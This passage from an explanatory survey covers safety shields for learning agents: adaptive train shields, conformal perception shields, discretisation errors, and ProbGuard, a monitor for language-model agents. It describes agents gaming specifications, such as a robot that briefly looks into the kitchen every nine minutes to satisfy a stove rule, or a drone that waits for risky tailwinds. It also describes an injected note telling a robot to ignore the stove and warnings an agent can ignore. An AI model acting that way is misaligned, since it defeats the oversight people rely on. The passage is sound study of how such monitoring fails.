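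One repair is to leave the changeable quantities open in the shield and estimate them during each run. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, do this for systems that move continuously. In one example, a train must stop before a given point on a track of unknown slope. If the brakes slow the train at a rate B and the slope adds at most F to its acceleration, a train at speed v can stop within a distance of

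v² / (2(B − F))

The shield lets the train accelerate only if it could still stop in time after accelerating until the next decision. At 40 metres per second, with a braking deceleration of B = 1 metre per second squared and a slope effect of at most F = 0.3, the stopping distance is 1,143 metres. If measurements show that the slope ahead adds at most 0.1, the distance falls to 889 metres and the train can brake later. An expert proves in advance that the rule is safe for every slope within the bounds, so only the bounds have to change during the run.

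Measurements are noisy, so each new bound may be wrong. The shield therefore starts each run with an error budget, and every new bound uses up part of it. To get a bound that is wrong with probability at most ε, the shield averages n measurements and adds a margin of

σ · z / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the margin is 0.56 for one measurement and 0.11 for 25. Measurements from further away need an additional margin because the slope may differ there.

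The agent can learn when to use this budget, but it must decide without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could take 100 measurements, compute a bound from each with a 1% chance of error, and keep the most favourable one. That bound would be wrong about 63% of the time.

Feng and colleagues prove that an entire run stays safe with probability at least 1 minus its error budget. Budgets add up over runs, so if each of 10,000 training runs has a budget of 10⁻⁷, the probability that at least one becomes unsafe is at most 0.001. The table compares the adaptive shield with a fixed shield that keeps its initial bounds, with results averaged over three random seeds. Neither shielded agent crashed in any task.

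| Task | Reward without shield | Reward with fixed shield | Reward with adaptive shield | Training crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

The theorem assumes that the unknown quantities don't change within a run. Bounds that apply to the whole run, such as one on the strength of the brakes, can only tighten, so if rain starts halfway through, the shield keeps using the value for dry track. The shield can handle a slope that varies along the track because the designer supplied a limit on how quickly it varies, and the shield loosens its bound on the slope as the train moves. A designer could in principle handle change over time the same way,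 but would need to know how fast the brakes can weaken.

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) adapt a shield without a formula for the dynamics. In their robot simulations, hidden properties such as friction, mass and gravity differ from run to run. Before training the policy, the researchers train neural networks to represent a range of possible dynamics as weighted sums of a few basic functions. During a run, the method finds the weights that best fit the observed transitions and uses them to predict where each candidate action would lead. The shield rejects an action if the prediction puts the robot too close to a hazard, allowing for a margin based on recent prediction errors.

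In training, the hidden values ranged from 0.3 to 1.7. Kwon and colleagues tested the robots with values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training penalty for risky actions, kept violations low and rewards competitive in all tasks. The competing methods did worse overall, even though they received the true hidden values.

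The guarantee is much weaker than a limit on the violation probability. It says that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε̄ · (1 − δ)

Here δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds its margin, and ε̄ is a number between 0 and 1 that is 0 if a safe action is available at every step. With the paper's setting of δ = 0.02, the formula permits an average of 20 violations per 1,000 steps even if ε̄ is 0. Without more information, ε̄ could be 1, and the formula would then permit a violation at every step. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" where the data used to train the networks poorly cover extreme conditions.

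### When the model omits something

Leaving out irrelevant details makes many shields computable, but the designer has to judge correctly which details are irrelevant. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield cannot prevent dangerous behaviour if its model lacks the aspect that makes the behaviour dangerous. For example, a delivery drone's model can leave out temperature if the only danger is hitting a building, but not if the drone can also fall because cold weather drains its battery.

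An omitted variable can also undermine the claim that a shield works for every policy. Suppose a drone must cross ten gaps between buildings, and a tailwind blows half the time. Each crossing has a 0.05 probability of a crash in the tailwind and is safe otherwise. If the engineer's data come from a controller that ignored the wind, the average risk is 0.025 per gap. A model without wind then puts the risk over all ten crossings at 0.22, so a shield with p = 0.25 would not intervene. But a learning agent that can sense the wind may learn to wait for the tailwind at every gap because it saves time, which makes its real violation probability 0.40.

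No amount of data from the old controller would reveal this, because the observed failure rate would settle at 0.025. The engineer could check whether the rate differs when the data is split by other recorded quantities. Adding a yes-or-no variable for the wind corrects the model but can double its number of states. To avoid adding states, the engineer could keep the small model and give each crossing a failure probability interval from 0 to 0.05. The shield is then safe against an agent that times its crossings, but it also restricts agents that don't.

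### When the agent misperceives its state

Most shields base their decisions on the current state, so misidentifying that state can lead to a wrong decision. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep the agent out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

Tracking every state the agent might be in, as Carr and colleagues do, solves the problem if the designer can list which observations are possible in each state. For a camera, the designer would need a model of which images each state can produce. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* notes that computing policies that are certain to reach a goal and avoid all hazards under partial observation can take exponential time, although solvers often perform well in practice.

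Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, test a shield on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. Their method doesn't model the camera. They first compute a θ-shield as if perception were perfect. They then use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to turn the network's single estimate into a set of possible states. The set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, where α is chosen by the user. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set. For example, if the aircraft could be either left of the centre line or on it, and steering left is forbidden when it is left of the line, the shield forbids steering left.

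The method uses calibration images with known positions to decide how large the sets must be. For each image, it computes an error that measures how poorly the network rated the true position. With 99 images and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 95th smallest error. The set for a new image contains every position whose error is no greater than the cut-off.

The probability applies to each image, not to a whole run. With α = 0.05, an aircraft that processes 100 images will on average get five sets that omit its true position. To keep the chance of any omission in 100 images below 1%, a designer could set α to 0.0001, but this takes at least 9,999 calibration images. With fewer, the method has to include every possible position in each set. An omission doesn't always cause an accident, since the action may still be safe in the true state.

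The probability is also an average over conditions. If a tenth of the images come from dusk, sets that are right 99% of the time in daylight and only 59% of the time at dusk meet the 95% target. The calibration images must also come from the same distribution as those the aircraft will see, but the shield and the policy affect where the aircraft goes and therefore which images it sees. Scarbro and colleagues present their safety guarantee for each action as a goal, because it would require calibration data from the distribution that the most dangerous permitted policy produces.

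An action that must be safe in several states at once is more likely to fail the test, so the agent can run out of allowed actions. This also affects what one can prove about total risk. For perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues show that if a θ-shield always leaves at least one action and the agent starts in a safe state, the violation probability within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

An action's risk includes the chance of entering a bad state immediately, so if the shield allows only actions with risk at most θ, the agent survives each step with probability at least 1 − θ. For θ = 0.01, the chance of entering a bad state within 100 steps is therefore at most 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, as in the earlier example of repeated 1% risks. This bound can fail if the shield falls back to the safest available action, because that action's risk may exceed θ.

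Scarbro and colleagues used model checking to assess the aircraft's overall safety, with measured error rates in place of the camera and network. The conformal shield could make the aircraft less likely to reach an unsafe position than a shield that trusted the network's single estimate. That result depends on the error rates in use matching the measured ones.

### When states are continuous

Positions and speeds vary continuously, but model checking usually needs a finite list of states. Designers commonly divide the range of each quantity into cells to get one. However, an action's effects can differ between points in the same cell, so the action may have no single probability of leading to a given next cell.

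Suppose a robot moves half a metre per step towards a hazard, and the model uses cells one metre long. From the front half of a cell, the robot always enters the next one, and from the back half it never does. An engineer who counts transitions would estimate a probability of 0.5 of entering the next cell on each step. If the hazard is five metres from the back edge of the robot's first cell, the robot is certain to reach it within ten steps, but the model gives this a probability of only 0.62.

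An interval MDP avoids this error by including every probability that occurs somewhere in the cell, here from 0 to 1. The worst case is then correctly 1, but the model also allows the robot to cross a whole cell at every step, so a shield may stop it much too early. Smaller cells reduce the error, but with four quantities, halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 16.

Checking safety only at decision times can cause a similar error. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and makes one decision per second can hit a two-metre-wide pole between two checked positions. The proof for Feng and colleagues' train shield covers all times between decisions and does not require dividing positions and speeds into cells. They criticise cell-based shields for losing precision and safety, and for scaling poorly as the number of quantities grows.

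The method requires an expert to write the equations of motion, devise a safe control rule and find a condition that remains true throughout the run. The four case studies produced 32 statements to prove. A theorem prover handled 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. At runtime, the shield only has to update its bounds and evaluate a formula, which added at most 15% to the training time.

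Gaussian processes are another way to model unknown continuous dynamics. They infer a whole function from scattered measurements by assuming how smoothly it varies. Feng and colleagues object that the resulting guarantees depend on assumptions that are nearly impossible to check by experiment. Their own train shield also relies on a smoothness assumption, but it is an explicit limit on how fast the slope can change, which an engineer can compare with a survey of the track.

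### When there is no model to check

An agent that learns from camera images may have no list of states. Brorholt and colleagues mention two approaches to this problem. Goodall and colleagues simulate future runs in a learned latent model, a neural network that represents each situation as a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. Bethell and colleagues learn the shield itself with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, and adjust the safety threshold in a later phase of reinforcement learning.

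Simulation can estimate the risk in a learned model as precisely as the designer wants, but the estimate is only as accurate as the model. For example, if the training data contained no black ice, the model might predict a skid with probability 0.02 where the true probability is 0.2, and more simulated runs would bring the estimate closer to 0.02.

A latent model represents each state as a list of numbers, and the same list hardly ever occurs twice, so a designer can't compute intervals from counts and has to bound the network's prediction error another way. Kwon and colleagues set their margin from recent errors, which works if the next error resembles them. If conditions change suddenly, the margin may be too small, as when a car reaches ice after a kilometre of dry road.

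### When the specification leaves out a harm

A shield blocks only the harms in its specification. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A fire could start after six minutes without the robot breaking this rule. The robot could also satisfy the rule by looking into the kitchen for a second every nine minutes, and a learning agent may well find that behaviour if doing so leaves more time for rewarded tasks.

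If the specification omits a harm, neither the safety threshold nor the confidence level limits the probability of that harm. A more accurate model doesn't help either, because the states where the harm occurs aren't labeled "bad". A shield can even make the omission worse. Könighofer and colleagues say that one advantage of enforcing safety rules with a shield is that the reward function can be simpler. But if a designer drops a general penalty for damage because the shield already prevents collisions, the agent no longer has any reason to avoid other kinds of damage.

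Harm from inaction is easy to overlook. A drone carrying medicine can avoid every collision by never taking off, but then the patient goes without the medicine. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a shield can at least keep the agent out of states from which success is impossible, for example by stopping the drone from draining its battery on the way. The drone could still wait forever. A deadline would prevent that, but the patient may need the medicine before the deadline.

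Designers can add rules after accidents and near misses. For harms that are hard to define, they can keep penalties in the reward, which discourage a harm without limiting its probability. Könighofer and colleagues note that shields work alongside such penalties.

### Shields for language-model agents

Wang and Wei apply probabilistic model checking to agents that use a language model to choose their actions. Their system, ProbGuard, records complete runs of the agent and describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts the transitions between these descriptions. For example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 observed steps, which gives a probability of about 0.17. During a new run, the model checker PRISM computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the current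 description. If this probability is too high, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The tests used simulated household tasks and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Response and risk limit | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop above 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop above 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop above 0.3 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
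| Stop above 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn above 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest limit cut unsafe runs by 94%, but at least 87% of runs then ended with neither an accident nor a completed task. Cancelling 87% of runs at random before they began would have left about 5.3% of all runs unsafe and 7.7% completed. The monitor's stops were therefore better targeted than random ones, but most of the reduction came from cutting so many runs short. The warning was more useful because it cut unsafe runs by about two thirds and kept 80% of the completed tasks.

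Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. With a risk limit of 0.7, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives, and it warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead in seven scenarios. It raised false alarms on 75% of the safe drives when the limit was 0.5, and on all of them when it was 0.3.

Unlike the shields in earlier sections, ProbGuard includes the agent's own behaviour in its model, so it predicts what this agent will probably do next rather than what the safest policy could achieve. Changing the language model or the prompt can therefore invalidate the probabilities. The warnings also change the agent's behaviour, so the recorded runs no longer describe an agent that receives them. Because a warning only adds text to the prompt, the agent can ignore it.

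The data fall well short of what the remaining assumptions require. Wang and Wei used 30 recorded runs per task. They calculate that estimating the risk to within 0.1 at 95% confidence would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. An error of 0.1 is as large as the strictest risk limit in the table. The driving scenarios would need 185 to 1,016 runs for a weaker guarantee, which treats transitions that never occurred in the data as impossible.

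Even with enough runs, the calculation covers only errors in the estimated probabilities. Wang and Wei acknowledge that the agent's behaviour may depend on earlier events that the yes-or-no facts leave out. This is a particular concern for language models, which choose each action based on the preceding text. If, early in a run, a robot reads a note telling it to ignore the stove, its later behaviour can change even if every recorded fact stays the same.
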